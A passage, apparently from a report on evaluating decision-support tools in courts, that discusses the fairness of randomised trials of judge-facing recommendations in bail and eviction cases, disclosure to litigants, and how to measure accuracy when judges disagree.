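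### Whether randomising cases is unfair

Courts already let chance affect defendants' liberty by assigning many cases to judges partly at random. This can matter far more than randomizing whether a judge sees a recommendation, which some people will object to because it makes liberty depend on chance. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, whereas showing the recommendation in Dane County changed agreement with it by 5.6 points. In a trial like Dane County's, a human judge also decides every case under the same law.

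The objection to a randomised trial is stronger when good evidence already shows that the tool helps or harms. One group would then knowingly receive worse treatment, so the court should not start the trial, or should stop one already under way. An independent committee could review the results at fixed points and end the trial early. If the court intends to introduce the tool anyway, it can randomise the order in which courtrooms receive it, so that every courtroom eventually gets it. This design is easier to defend, but it gives weaker evidence when there are only a few courtrooms.

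Litigants also have a reasonable claim to know about the trial. Telling them creates a difficulty for bail studies like Dane County's, which assume that a recommendation affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. The court could tell everyone that a trial is under way but withhold each person's group until the study has finished measuring outcomes. A court that finds this limit on openness unacceptable would have to use a different reference standard.

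### Questions without a right answer

A harder objection is that accuracy means little when good judges disagree about the law. If a panel splits two to one, the majority is not necessarily right. The results should still include such cases. The court can report accuracy for cases where the panel was unanimous and give the share of split cases separately. It can also assess parts of a case separately, since whether a landlord served notice on time may have a clear answer even if the fairness of the eviction does not.

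Researchers can test some aspects of a system's quality without knowing the right answer. For example, they can reverse the order of the arguments or replace the defendant's name and see whether the system's suggestion changes.

Random assignment also remains useful in disputed cases, because it measures how the tool influences judges' decisions. Suppose tenants win 40% of contested evictions when judges decide without the tool and 32% when they see its suggestions. This would show that the tool has made the court less favourable to tenants without any change in the law, though not which rate is correct. A study would need about 560 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.
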